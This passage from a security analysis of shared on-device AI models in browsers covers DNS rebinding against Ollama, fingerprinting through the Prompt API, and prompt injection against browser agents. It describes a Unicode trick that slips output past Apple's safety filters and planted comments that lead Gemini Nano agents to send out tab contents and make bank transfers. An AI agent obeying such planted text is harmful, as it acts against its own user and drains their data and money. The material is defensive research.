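The browser decides based on the IP address it is about to connect to, so changing where a domain name points doesn't help the attacker. Only pages with a secure connection can ask for the permission, and a rebinding page has to use plain HTTP, so the browser should block its requests to Ollama without showing a prompt. A test in Firefox's source code, available on Searchfox, checks for this behaviour.

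Since October 2026, Chrome has also asked all users for permission by default before opening an insecure http connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The victim of a rebinding attack would normally have to give this permission before the malicious page could load.

The NemoClaw attack should therefore fail in current versions of Chrome and Firefox. Luz said the team had tested it with Firefox but did not give the version. Firefox had turned on its protection only five weeks before the report came out, so the successful test is weak evidence that the attack still works in Firefox.

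van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, likewise concluded that the permission stops traditional DNS rebinding, but mentioned a newer variant that reportedly gets past it. That variant directs a whole browser window to the local address. The restrictions cover requests made by a page and by frames inside it, but not the navigation of a whole window. Van Ieperen had not verified the attack, and noted that it opens a new window, which makes it easier for the user to notice.

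Attacks that don't need rebinding can come from an https page, which is allowed to ask the user for access. This applies to the Ollama Desktop flaw and to the three servers that Duma's page could use directly. In Chromium, the user sees a request to "Access other apps and services on this device" (ericlaw, 2023, *Web Weirdness*). The request mentions neither Ollama nor the possibility that the site could change a model.

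Some users will allow a website to contact local addresses when the browser asks. Van Ieperen visited 45,000 websites with an automated browser and found many requests to local addresses, mostly from bot detection scripts, developers' mistakes and sites trying to contact their own desktop programs. Van Ieperen warns that frequent prompts could teach people to accept them out of habit.

The permission applies only to websites. Native programs and extensions with host permission for the local address can still contact Ollama without a permission prompt. If the shopping assistant's developer turned malicious, the extension could alter the mail assistant's template without bypassing the browser's protections.

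### Models from the browser's own updater

Chrome's updater delivers Gemini Nano, and websites and extensions can't replace the model or change its template. To plant instructions in every application's session, an attacker would have to compromise Google's release process or take control of the user's machine. Either is much harder than luring someone to a web page, though a compromised release could affect far more people than one altered copy of a model in Ollama.

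An updater provides this protection only if it checks what it downloads. In January 2026, researchers at Striga disclosed that Ollama's Windows updater lacked such a check. Borecraft, a publisher of security bulletins, wrote in May that Ollama had not responded.

### One weakness in many applications

Even if nobody can alter the shared model, a text that manipulates it in one application may also work in the others. RSAC, which runs the security conference of the same name, demonstrated this with the model that Apple supplies to apps on its phones and computers.

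Apple uses one filter to check the prompt before it reaches the model and another to check the answer before it reaches the app. If either filter finds unsafe content, the call fails. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* explains that an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email must therefore both make the model follow them and get the result past the filters.

For the first problem, RSAC used a Neural Exec, a pair of text fragments, found by optimisation, that make a model carry out whatever instruction is between them. The fragments look like gibberish to a person. The attacker can change the instruction without searching for new fragments, and can embed the whole sequence in ordinary text that someone else wrote.

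For the second, RSAC used a Unicode character that makes software display the characters after it from right to left, as in Arabic or Hebrew. The hidden instruction was for the model to output this character followed by an offensive sentence spelled backwards. The filters found no offensive words in the backwards text, but the sentence appeared in the normal order on the user's screen.

RSAC tested the combination 100 times. Each time, it randomly chose a system prompt of the kind a developer might write, a harmful sentence and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the attack. The attack succeeded 76 times. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 67 and 83 percent. The exact rate matters less here than the variety of system prompts, which suggests that the same trigger would work in many apps, whatever their developers had told the model to do.

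The test measured whether the model would produce a forbidden sentence. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might also reach health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app, but RSAC did not demonstrate this in a real app. The damage would depend on what each app lets the model read and do. An app that only displays a summary could show the user a false one, while an app that acts on the model's answers could do more harm.

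RSAC also estimated that the attack could have affected between 100,000 and more than 1 million users. It started with the number of App Store reviews for apps that Apple had presented as using the model, assumed that 0.5 to 5 percent of customers write a review, and then estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the Apple model. The tenfold range in the assumed review rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. RSAC found no sign that anyone had used the attack against real users.

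Sharing a model doesn't necessarily increase the average number of applications that a given attack affects. Suppose that three assistants use different models, and that a malicious text has a one in ten chance of fooling each model, independently of the others. If they instead share one model with the same chance of being fooled, the text fools either all three or none, but the average is still 0.3 assistants.

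| | Three different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of assistants fooled | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one is fooled | 27.1% | 10% |
| Chance that all three are fooled | 0.1% | 10% |

In this example, sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one assistant fails but a hundred times more likely that all of them fail. The real difference is probably smaller, because models from different companies are trained in similar ways and often have similar weaknesses. Applications that share a model can also differ in how they prepare text for it, so an attack may work in only some of them.

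The table also assumes that attackers put the same effort into every model. RSAC argues that a model in many apps is a more attractive target. An attacker who spends a month searching for a trigger gains more if the model is in a thousand apps than if it is in one, so a widely shared model will probably face better attacks. This is a disadvantage of sharing even if the shared model is no weaker than the others.

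### Can one patch protect everyone?

A supplier can also repair a shared model, or the filters around it, for every application at once. RSAC reported its attack to Apple on October 15, 2025, and Apple introduced protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026. Users who installed the update got the protection in all their apps, and the apps' developers didn't have to do anything. If each app had come with its own copy of the model, every developer would have had to learn of the problem and release an update, and unmaintained apps would have stayed vulnerable.

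This is an advantage, but the fix took more than five months. During that time, developers could not repair Apple's model, and RSAC writes that users could do little except avoid apps that combined it with sensitive data. Developers could have defeated the Unicode trick themselves by removing the special character before displaying an answer, so that the offensive sentence appeared backwards. But the hidden instruction would still have controlled the model, and an attacker who wanted a false summary might not have needed any words that the filters block.

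It's also unclear how long the protection will last. RSAC says that Apple hardened its systems "against this attack", which is a narrower claim than saying the model now resists hidden instructions. An attacker can install the update and search for a new trigger on their own device.

Ollama's developers took an hour to fix the desktop app and six days to release a fix for the flaw Doussot found. In both cases, a program had failed to check where a request came from, so programmers could fix it by adding the check. A model's tendency to obey certain texts can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code. The supplier can filter the known triggers or train the model further, but then has to test whether the change harms the applications that depend on the model.

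An update can also introduce a new weakness into every application that uses the model. Chrome updates Gemini Nano without notifying the applications that use it. The shopping assistant's developer could regularly test whether the assistant resists malicious product pages on a machine with the latest Chrome, but would learn of a problem only after some users had the new model.

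## What can an ordinary website learn or take from a shared model?

The shop's website in the running example can call the Prompt API without exploiting any flaw, because Chrome has allowed secure sites to use it since version 148. The proposal's own privacy review, *Self-Review Questionnaire*, lists two kinds of information that the interface exposes: whether the model is available and how it responds to given inputs. Each prompt the shop sends also uses the visitor's processor and electricity.

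### How a download helps identify a browser

Fingerprinting means recognising a browser by its features, such as its fonts, time zone and screen size. It lets a site recognise a visitor who has deleted the site's cookies, and lets two sites work out that they had the same visitor. Researchers measure in bits how much a feature reveals. Each bit halves the number of browsers that could be the visitor's, so about 33 bits would single out one person among eight billion. Trackers usually combine many features that each reveal little.

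The built-in model adds one more, because Chrome keeps one copy for all sites and its download status is the same everywhere. `availability()` has four possible results, which give at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average is lower if some results are more common than others. For results with shares p₁ to p₄, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

If 60 percent of browsers returned "unavailable", 25 percent "downloadable" and 15 percent "available", with hardly any in the middle of a download, a site would gain an average of about 1.35 bits of information per browser.

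A browser that downloads separate pieces for separate tasks reveals more. The Web Machine Learning Community Group considers a browser that has separate fine-tunings, or sets of specialised weights, for the options of its summarizer. Summaries come in four types, two formats and three lengths, which makes 24 combinations. The group says that their download status provides about 6.6 bits. It doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches

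log₂(4 × 24) = log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6

This counts one combination in one state, which gives 96 possibilities. But a page can ask about all 24 combinations. If each combination had its own independent download, there would be 4²⁴ possible sets of answers, or 48 bits. The group's wording could also mean one fine-tuning for each type, each format and each length, nine in all, which would give up to 18 bits.

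| What the browser downloads | Possible sets of answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 4 | 2 bits |
| 24 fine-tunings, as the draft seems to count them | 96 | 6.6 bits |
| Nine independent fine-tunings | 262,144 | 18 bits |
| 24 independent fine-tunings | About 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 48 bits |

Real browsers would stay far below the last two figures. Most users would have no fine-tunings or only the popular ones, and a computer that can't run the base model returns "unavailable" for all of them. Chrome adds LoRA weights to its base model only for certain interfaces. Still, a browser that splits a model into many optional downloads could reveal more than the draft's 6.6 bits.

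A website can also learn from an "unavailable" result, which suggests that the computer is too cheap or old to meet the hardware requirements that Chrome for Developers lists, although an employer's policy can produce the same result.

### Ways to hide the download, and their costs

The draft's first defence is masking. The browser returns "downloadable" even if the model is already there or on its way, until the site has successfully started a download or created a session. After that, the site gets the true status for the options it used. Clearing the site's stored data resets this. A new site can therefore see only "unavailable" or "downloadable", which reveals at most one bit. The drawback is that honest developers may warn visitors about a download of several gigabytes that won't happen. The draft recommends masking where a browser maker thinks it necessary, but doesn't require a particular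 scheme.

A site could instead call `create()` to find out whether the model is already downloaded. The draft tries to make this impractical by requiring user interaction before a download starts. A download also changes the model's status for every site, so later checks no longer reveal the original status. The interaction requirement causes a delay for developers, who can't fetch the model until the user does something.

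However, the December 2025 draft leaves a gap because `create()` checks for user interaction only if a download has to start. Without a click, the call succeeds if the model is already there; otherwise it fails and nothing downloads, so the status doesn't change. A page could therefore get around the masking repeatedly without the visitor noticing. MDN describes a stricter rule that requires recent interaction for every new session. A browser that follows this rule closes the gap for pages the visitor never interacts with.

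The defence also depends on pages being unable to restore the earlier status, so the browser should finish the download even if a page cancels its request for a session. A user who leaves a page after a few seconds may still receive the whole model.

Pages should not be able to make the browser delete models either. The draft gives the example of a browser that offers 100 language pairs for translation and keeps the 30 most recently used. A page could request 30 new pairs to push out all the old ones and reset their status. A browser can avoid this by refusing new downloads when space is short, but users may then be unable to get a language they need because languages they no longer use are taking up the space. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when disk space runs short, so a site that stores very large files might be able to trigger a deletion deliberately, though this attack is only theoretical.

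The most thorough solution is to download the model separately for each site, as browsers already do for most stored files. One site's download then reveals nothing to another. But a 4 GB model takes 27 minutes to download at 20 megabits per second, the modest speed in the draft's example, and ten sites would need 40 GB of disk space. The browser could save the space by storing only one copy while still downloading the model again for each site.

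The browser could also fake the later downloads by waiting as long as the first one took. This uses less bandwidth but is less private. A page can fetch other files at the same time, and if they arrive at full speed, the model's download is probably fake. The first site could also send a message to sites that later trigger a fake download by using its own traffic to slow the real one, since the fake download would take just as long.

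Cáceres (2025), writing for the W3C's reviewers, warned that two sites could also compare download progress to identify a user. The draft makes this harder by reporting progress as a fraction of what remains, so a site that joins when the download is 90 percent complete sees progress start from zero. However, both sites would still see the download finish at the same moment. The reviewers preferred that the browser itself ask the user's permission and show the progress, without telling the site anything.

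### When the language is the secret

Some downloads reveal personal information as well as helping a site recognise the browser. If a user has downloaded a translator between English and a minority language, a site might guess the user's ethnic origin or family background. That information is dangerous in some countries, and a site can act on it without knowing who the user is. The same problem can arise with a summarizer that downloads extra weights for certain languages.

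The draft allows a fake download in this case, even if the other defences are in place. When a session takes two or three seconds to start, the site can't be sure whether the user already had the translator or downloaded it quickly over a fast connection. However, a determined site may detect the fake in the way described above.

The W3C reviewers suggested a simpler approach. The browser would fetch the languages the user understands, and possibly the page's language, together with the main model. Sites could then no longer choose which languages to request. Cáceres acknowledged that a site could still probe by declaring a different page language on each visit, but this would be much more visible.

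### What the answers reveal

Chrome doesn't let websites look up which version of Gemini Nano it has, but they may be able to infer the version from the model's answers. A site's operator can test prompts on each known version, choose the ones that the versions answer differently, and have the page run them in visitors' browsers. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, one answer may not be enough to identify the version, but the page can repeat the prompt.

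Chrome also installs a larger or smaller variant of the model depending on the graphics processor, so a website could learn something about the hardware from the model's answers or their speed. If three variants and two versions were in use, and all six combinations were equally common, identifying the combination would provide log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information.

The draft's preferred remedy is to tie each model version to a browser version, which sites can already see, so that the model's behaviour would reveal nothing new. Chrome is less strict, since it checks for new models whenever it starts, and a browser that uses the operating system's model may be unable to control which version it gets. Strict pairing could also require a new model with every browser update, and the download status would then change more often. The browser can keep using the old model until the new one arrives, but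 during that time the user belongs to a small group with an unusual combination of browser and model versions.

The delay before the first answer may reveal whether the model was used recently. Wilson (2025), in *Question on Prompt API session persistence & keeping model loaded*, reported that Chrome unloaded the model after about six minutes of inactivity and took about ten seconds to reload it. If the shop's page gets a quick first answer, another page, an extension or a Chrome feature has probably used the model within the last few minutes. The page can't tell which. It would also have to wait before checking again, because its own prompt keeps the model loaded. These times come from one developer's tests, and Chrome's staff were already working on faster startup.

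### Comparison with WebGPU

Removing the shared model would not stop fingerprinting, because sites that run their own models use WebGPU, which gives pages detailed access to the graphics processor. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured what this access reveals. Volunteers opened a test page and pressed a button, and the page ran small drawing and computing tasks. Removing duplicates left 1,095 complete records. The table groups together records from browsers that looked identical.

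| What the page recorded | Groups | Largest group | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPU features and limits | 122 | 168 | 5.19 bits |
| Results of the test tasks | 16 | 238 | 3.25 bits |
| Results and their timing | 1,095 | 1 | 10.10 bits |

The features and limits alone, which a page can read without running any task, provided more than twice as much identifying information as a single model's download status can. With timing included, all 1,095 browsers had unique signatures. This gives 10.10 bits (log₂ 1,095), the maximum for a sample of this size, so it doesn't mean that a signature would be unique among millions of browsers.

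Timing also varies from one visit to the next. Of 80 returning browsers, 57 kept the same full signature, while all 80 kept the same features and limits. A tracker would have to tolerate small changes, making it more likely to confuse similar machines. WebGPU may also add little to existing methods, since older features such as fonts and screen size already made 1,091 of the 1,095 records unique.

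Santos-Grueiro also found a signal that, like the shared model's download status, can carry over from one site to another. The browser has to compile a program before the graphics processor can run it, and compiling it again can be faster because some part of the system has kept the result. On a Windows computer with an AMD processor, a page could tell a first compilation from a repeated one across origins with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between tabs of the same origin, the score was close to chance, so the effect depends on the exact setup.

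Libraries such as WebLLM send the same programs to everyone who uses a given model. A page might therefore compile one of these programs to find out whether the visitor has run that model elsewhere, although the study did not try this. Keeping a separate store of compiled programs for each site should prevent this. In a simulation of this defence on an Apple M1, the signal almost disappeared and compilation took only about half a millisecond longer.

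There is little sign that sites do any of this when a page loads. Santos-Grueiro's crawler tried 10,000 popular sites and loaded 7,477. It found traces of WebGPU on 56, none of which ran work on the graphics processor. On 28 of them, the code was close to code associated with fingerprinting. The crawler did not click or log in, so it would have missed anything that starts later.

### Answering other people's prompts

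A website can also use a shared model as a source of free computing. Suppose the shop also runs a text-writing service. When a customer of that service sends a prompt, the shop's server passes it to the page of a visitor browsing for shoes. The visitor's copy of Gemini Nano writes the answer, and the page sends it back. With 1,000 visitors at a time and 20 tokens per second from each, the shop could produce 100 answers of 200 tokens every second without paying for a graphics processor.

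Small models are not good enough for many of the scheme's customers. The customers' prompts would also reach strangers' computers, whose owners could read them or return false answers. The scheme is better suited to bulk work that isn't confidential, such as writing spam or sorting product reviews.

The W3C's reviewers raised this danger in August 2025, in the assessment they later withdrew, and compared it to websites that secretly mined cryptocurrency. They also complained that the draft had no guardrails. Denicola, then the specification's editor, replied "This is false" and pointed to the draft's section on shared resources. In November, Cáceres answered that this section covers interference between pages, not "taking value from the user". His reading is fair, because a queue can keep the shop from slowing other pages and still let it use all the idle time on the visitor's machine.

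The reviewers thought such use inappropriate for wealthy sites that already earn money from their visitors, but reasonable for a hobby site with no income. They also noted that sites could already do this with JavaScript and WebGPU. A shared model makes it easier because the site doesn't have to deliver several gigabytes of weights. If a browser sent the prompts to a cloud service that the user pays for, a site could also use up the user's subscription.

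In April 2026, while Google was preparing the release, Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team wrote in the discussion of Bogadi's notice that many of the open issues could benefit from "non-normative best practices" on device resources. Browser makers would not be required to follow them.

### Slowing the model for other pages

A page that keeps the model busy can make other applications wait, whether or not the delay is intended. Addagada's measurements with Ollama on an Apple M4 imply that a three-billion-parameter model processes about 420 prompt tokens per second. At that speed, a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes almost ten seconds. If the shop's page submitted ten of these and Chrome handled requests strictly in order, the mail assistant would wait more than a minute and a half before the model started processing the user's message.

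Besides queues and rate limits, the draft specification suggests detecting abuse and treating background pages differently, but it requires no particular solution. For example, a background tab should not be able to block the page the user is viewing by calling the model in a loop. As a last resort, the browser may reject a request with an "UnknownError".

Chrome has some of these mechanisms. Chromium's model service queues pending tasks and assigns each session a priority, so Chrome can in principle let one application go ahead of another. Chromium's *Add exponential backoff to timeout handling of on-device model* introduced increasingly long pauses after the model times out, as an earlier change had done for crashes. Chrome also discards sessions left unused for a while.

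The context window limits how much work one prompt can cause. *Does Chrome’s Prompt API initialPrompts obey the 1,024-token limit* (Shedrach, 2025) cites limits of about 1,024 tokens per prompt and 4,096 per session, which may have changed since. A page can get around such limits by sending more prompts or opening more sessions. A quota for each site would be the most important limit against both unpaid work and blocked queues, but Google does not appear to have published one.

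Even harmless sites have had trouble with Chrome's queue. *kErrorUnknown* (Camden, June 2026) describes a demonstration page that asked the model for ten short posts, one after another. The second request failed every time with an unexplained error, and the other nine worked. Camden did not see the error on a new computer. Kenji Baheux, a product manager for Chrome, had seen similar failures after sending many prompts and letting the browser queue them. Baheux didn't know whether a certain number of waiting prompts caused the error, and advised developers to manage their own queues for now.

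A developer who follows that advice can control only their own application's requests. The mail assistant can send its prompts one at a time, but it cannot see or limit the requests the shop's page has queued.

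## What can text on a web page make a local assistant do?

A shop's page can affect the user without calling the model, because the shopping assistant extension reads the page. If a product review contains instructions for AI assistants, the extension puts them into a prompt along with the user's question, and the model may follow them. The harm depends on what the extension's developer lets the model do.

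### How an assistant becomes a confused deputy

Suppose the shopping assistant is an agent. Its system prompt lists a few tools, such as reading a tab, filling in a field or clicking a button, and tells the model to name the tool to use. The model can only write text, so the extension's code reads that text and carries out the action, using the extension's permission to access all sites.

Suppose a user opens a shop's page and asks a browser extension's assistant whether a pair of boots is waterproof. In a review on the page, a stranger has told assistants to look up the balance in the bank tab and send it to a particular address. If the model writes tool calls to do this, the extension reads the bank page and sends the balance. Chrome allows this because the user gave the extension access to every site. If the stranger had put a script on the page instead, the same-origin policy would have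 stopped it from reading the bank's data.

The extension has thus used its own authority for someone who lacks it, which makes it a confused deputy. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes browser agents this way, and the survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks.

The attack works because the assistant reads strangers' text, the user is signed in to other sites, and the extension can act in those sites' tabs. All three remain true when the model runs on the user's machine instead of a cloud server. The review still goes into the prompt, the browser still holds the cookies that keep the user signed in, and the extension still has its permissions.

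An agent can also carry data between sites without using another tab. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, note that an agent's history still contains what it read on earlier pages. If it has just helped the user with a payment, the next site can include instructions to enter the card details in a form there. They tested five browsers with agents and six models, mostly on made-up pages, and found that private data often crossed from one site to another.

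An agent can leak one site's data to another even without an attacker. For example, a page may show another site's page in a frame, which the outer page's scripts can't read. If the user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen and put the summary in a text box on the outer page, the summary may include text from the framed site. The outer page's scripts can then read that text in the text box.

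Developers can avoid a delay by keeping one session, with one long history, as the user moves between pages. Lan and Kaul did this in a prototype extension that screened pages with Gemini Nano, because starting a new session took about a second. A shopping assistant built the same way could still have text from the user's bank in its history when the user reached the shop.

### A test on Chrome's built-in model

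In May 2026, soon after Chrome opened the Prompt API to websites, the security company mint.security tried such attacks on Gemini Nano. Its *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two extensions it built for the test. Both run automatically when a page loads and give the page's text to the model. Their tools can fill in a form field, click an element, or send a web request with text from open tabs attached. The model chooses a tab by giving part of its address or title. None of the tools is specific to banking.

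One extension has the model plan all its actions in a single answer, in a format fixed by a schema, and then carries them out. The other works step by step. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one action, and the extension carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt. This continues until the model marks the task as finished. This extension can also list and read the open tabs. According to mint.security, products such as Perplexity's Comet browser and Claude for Chrome work in much the same way, with larger models and more tools.

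In the bank test, the imaginary victim has a bank's page open in one tab and opens a news article in another. Three of the four comments under the article are harmless. The fourth poses as an automated security notice and tells assistants to take four actions:

1. Send the contents of the bank tab to an outside address.
2. Enter the attacker's account number in the transfer form.
3. Enter an amount.
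4. Click the button that sends the money.

The extension that plans everything at once passed the comment to the model with the rest of the page. Gemini Nano returned all four actions in one answer, and the extension carried them out. The victim did not have to click anything or leave the article, and would see the completed transfer only when they returned to the bank's tab.

In the other test, the victim had eight more tabs open, including an email thread, a calendar, a list of cloud computing accounts, an internal code review and the bank. A comment under a different article contained an instruction to send the contents of every other tab in a single web request. The extension collected the address, title and visible text of each tab it could read, and sent everything to a server the testers controlled. This attack didn't require the comment's writer to know what the victim had open.

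The testers do not make clear which extension they used here. In their summary, they say it was not the one that made the transfer, but in their closing remarks they refer to the same agent in both cases. Either way, the attack needed only one action from the model. Attacks that need more steps may be harder, because the testers found that Gemini Nano tends to lose track after a few turns.

The wording of the injection made a large difference. An injection that tried to confuse the model about its role succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts against the extension that plans everything at once, while others in simple everyday language succeeded in 5 of 5. These figures are not a comparison of the two extensions.

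Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. A wording that fails all five times could plausibly have a success rate as high as 52 percent, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 48 percent. But the second wording probably does work better than the first. If they worked equally well and five of the ten attempts succeeded, all five successes would come from the same wording only 2 times in 252.

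*RIPA* (2026), a study of injections against robots controlled by language models, had the same problem with small samples. After five runs, every model seemed to either always fail or never fail. The main results came from 100 runs per attack, and the paper warns that small samples can make a model look safer or more vulnerable than it is.

The test has other limits. The bank was simulated, and a real one might have asked for a code before paying a new recipient. The testers wrote both extensions, which nobody else uses, and did not have them ask the user to confirm actions. The extensions also ran automatically on every page, while the popular assistants that Vekaria and colleagues audited started only when the user called on them or searched the web.

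mint.security writes that the same text would work against tens of millions of browsers, but this is an exaggeration. The Prompt API has no command for clicking buttons or reading other tabs, so the attack requires an assistant that adds such tools. What the test does show is that a model small enough for a laptop can turn a stranger's comment into working actions on another site.

The testers' best-supported conclusion is that running a model on the device protects privacy but doesn't provide security. Gemini Nano sent nothing to Google, whereas a cloud agent sends its provider the contents of every tab it reads. But the extension sent the same contents to the attacker, and running the model locally did not prevent this.

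### Who is responsible for the text in a prompt?

The testers found no bug in Chrome or Gemini Nano, and both behaved as designed. This partly fits Denicola's argument to the W3C's reviewers in August 2025 that injection was not a concern because developers supply the prompts and the interface does not let "uncontrolled web content" into their sessions.

The reviewers had not settled the question either. Earlier that month, one of them had asked whether a malicious page could display an item containing a malicious prompt, and mentioned research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Cáceres replied that this sounded like a more general societal problem. In their published assessment, the reviewers named prompt injection but did not explain how an attack would work.

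Denicola's description of the interface is correct, and the Chrome test doesn't contradict it. In both attacks, the extension's own code copied the comment into the prompt. A cloud model with the same tools would have received the comment in the same way. With the Prompt API but without the tools, a malicious comment could have produced a false answer but not a transfer.

But developers don't always write all of the prompt they supply. When the mail assistant summarises a stranger's email, the stranger has written part of the prompt. Calling the interface correctly can't fully prevent the problem, because current models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

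The interface is therefore not at fault in the way it would be if it let a page access another application's session. But injection is a foreseeable result of its intended use, so it belongs in the threat model that the reviewers requested. The draft rules that the Prompt API follows already include a warning to developers that a browser may send their text to the cloud. A warning about text from strangers would be just as useful, although it wouldn't stop an attack. Extension developers can do more to limit the damage, since they choose the tools and decide which actions need the user's approval.

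### Browser agents that people already use

Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had demonstrated a similar attack on Comet in August 2025. According to mint.security, a hidden comment on Reddit made Comet take the user's email address and a one-time password from an open Gmail tab and send both to the attacker. An agent that can do this might also get past a bank's security check if the bank emails its codes.

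More recent products also follow planted text. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four browser agents by asking them for a recommendation from a page of reviews made for the test. The planted text was either a direct instruction or a fake safety warning, and each agent faced each type 20 times. The table shows how often the agents recommended the attacker's listing.

| Browser agent | Direct instructions | Fake safety warnings |
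|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Comet | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |

Comet and the Codex browser ignored every direct instruction but acted on some of the warnings. A developer who tests an assistant only with direct instructions could easily overestimate its resistance. The test also shows that an attacker can profit without the agent's tools, because a planted recommendation is enough to cause a bad purchase if the user follows the shopping assistant's advice.

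Broader benchmarks give very different rates because their tasks and attacks differ. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers succeeded in an average of 19.6 percent of runs. No model openly refused in more than 1 percent of runs, so users would seldom have seen a warning. In the browser tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 62.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, the most susceptible model.

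Ordinary websites already contain instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for typical phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Many came from site owners who wanted to disrupt AI crawlers, for instance by telling them to return random numbers. Only 220 were in comments or other user contributions, the route that the Chrome test used, but the archive contains little from social media or pages that require a login.

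Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from pages a browser agent visited for its users. They combined these with examples from an earlier collection, for a total of 38,675 injections, about a quarter of them in user-written parts of a page. Comments and reviews may therefore be a more common route for injections on pages people visit with an agent than Khodayari and colleagues' archive suggests.

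### Are small models easier to fool?

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. Each model received every page in four formats, including plain text and HTML, the code that describes a page's structure. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection.

Models with up to eight billion parameters followed the injected instruction in 4.2 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 percent for groups of larger models. The small models' rate rose to 8.0 percent when they received the page as plain text instead of HTML, probably because many of the injections were in comments or invisible parts of the page. HTML marks this text as hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the article.

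This is a disadvantage for local assistants, which often combine a small model with plain text. HTML is much longer and quickly fills a small context window. In the experiment, HTML often exceeded the models' limits, and the run ended in an error. Some of the apparent resistance on HTML was therefore a failure to produce a summary.

The gap was larger in tests on other kinds of text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that a model had to use to prepare compliance records.

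| Test | Small models | Larger or commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Web summaries, all formats (Khodayari and colleagues) | 4.2% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Web summaries, plain text (Khodayari and colleagues) | 8.0% | 2.4% to 3.4% |
| Compliance documents (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*) | 83.8% to 89.7% | GPT-4o 55.8%; Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% |

The rows differ so much because the studies used different attacks. Khodayari and colleagues used injections they found on the web, many of them aimed at crawlers, while the document study used injections written for its tasks. Within each row, the small models did worse. Size is probably not the only reason, because the models also differ in age and training.

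Other studies show that a large model can be just as vulnerable. In *RIPA*, a model with 70 billion parameters obeyed every type of injection in every run, while one with eight billion resisted direct commands to ignore its instructions but failed when the attacker imitated the structure of a prompt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that resistance in a large public competition depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

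Small models are also worse at detecting attacks. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify pages that contained an injection. Judging by the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, Llama 3.1 8B recognised about 11 to 16 percent of these pages, and GPT-6 Astra about 96 percent. Using a laptop-sized model to screen pages for another model is therefore a weak defence unless the screening model has special training.

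But a model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues counted 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection during a task. In 74 percent of them, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked about it separately. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about one page in five.

None of these comparisons between small and large models included Gemini Nano. It is probably easier to fool than the strongest cloud models, as most small models were in direct comparisons, but how often it would be fooled in a normal assistant is unknown. RSAC's 76 percent success rate against Apple's similarly small model came from specially optimised text, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary malicious comment would work.

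### Searching for the right wording automatically

Attackers and security testers can both use a program to rewrite an injection until it works. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes one that runs inside the browser. The program creates a page with a hidden link that the agent has no reason to click, opens the page in a new tab and starts the agent. If the agent ignores the link, a language model rewrites the page based on what happened. An attack counts as successful only if the agent clicks the link, so no one has to judge whether an answer was suspicious.

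Cohen states in the abstract that AI browsers failed in 58 to 74 percent of cases by the tenth round, but describes these figures in the main text as a projection. Cohen also simulated the agent used in the experiment, so the figures should not be cited as failure rates of real products.

Chen and colleagues measured how often injections succeed when a program automatically rewrites the ones that fail. They placed each model in a sandbox with web pages, tools, messages and invented private data, and gave it a user's task. The program first tried an injection from the collection. If a checker found that the attack had failed, one model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection. The program then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 times. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change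 the agent's answer from those that had to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or message.

| Model | Original injection | After rewriting | Changing an answer | Changing files or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
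| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Every model looked fairly safe against the original injections. Kimi K2 resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5, but was far more vulnerable once the program could revise them. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 are much too large to run on a laptop, which is more evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model.

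Attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded on 78.9 percent of tasks within eight tries. In another test with that model, a detector screened the pages first, but the attacker still changed data in 194 cases. In 182 of those, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

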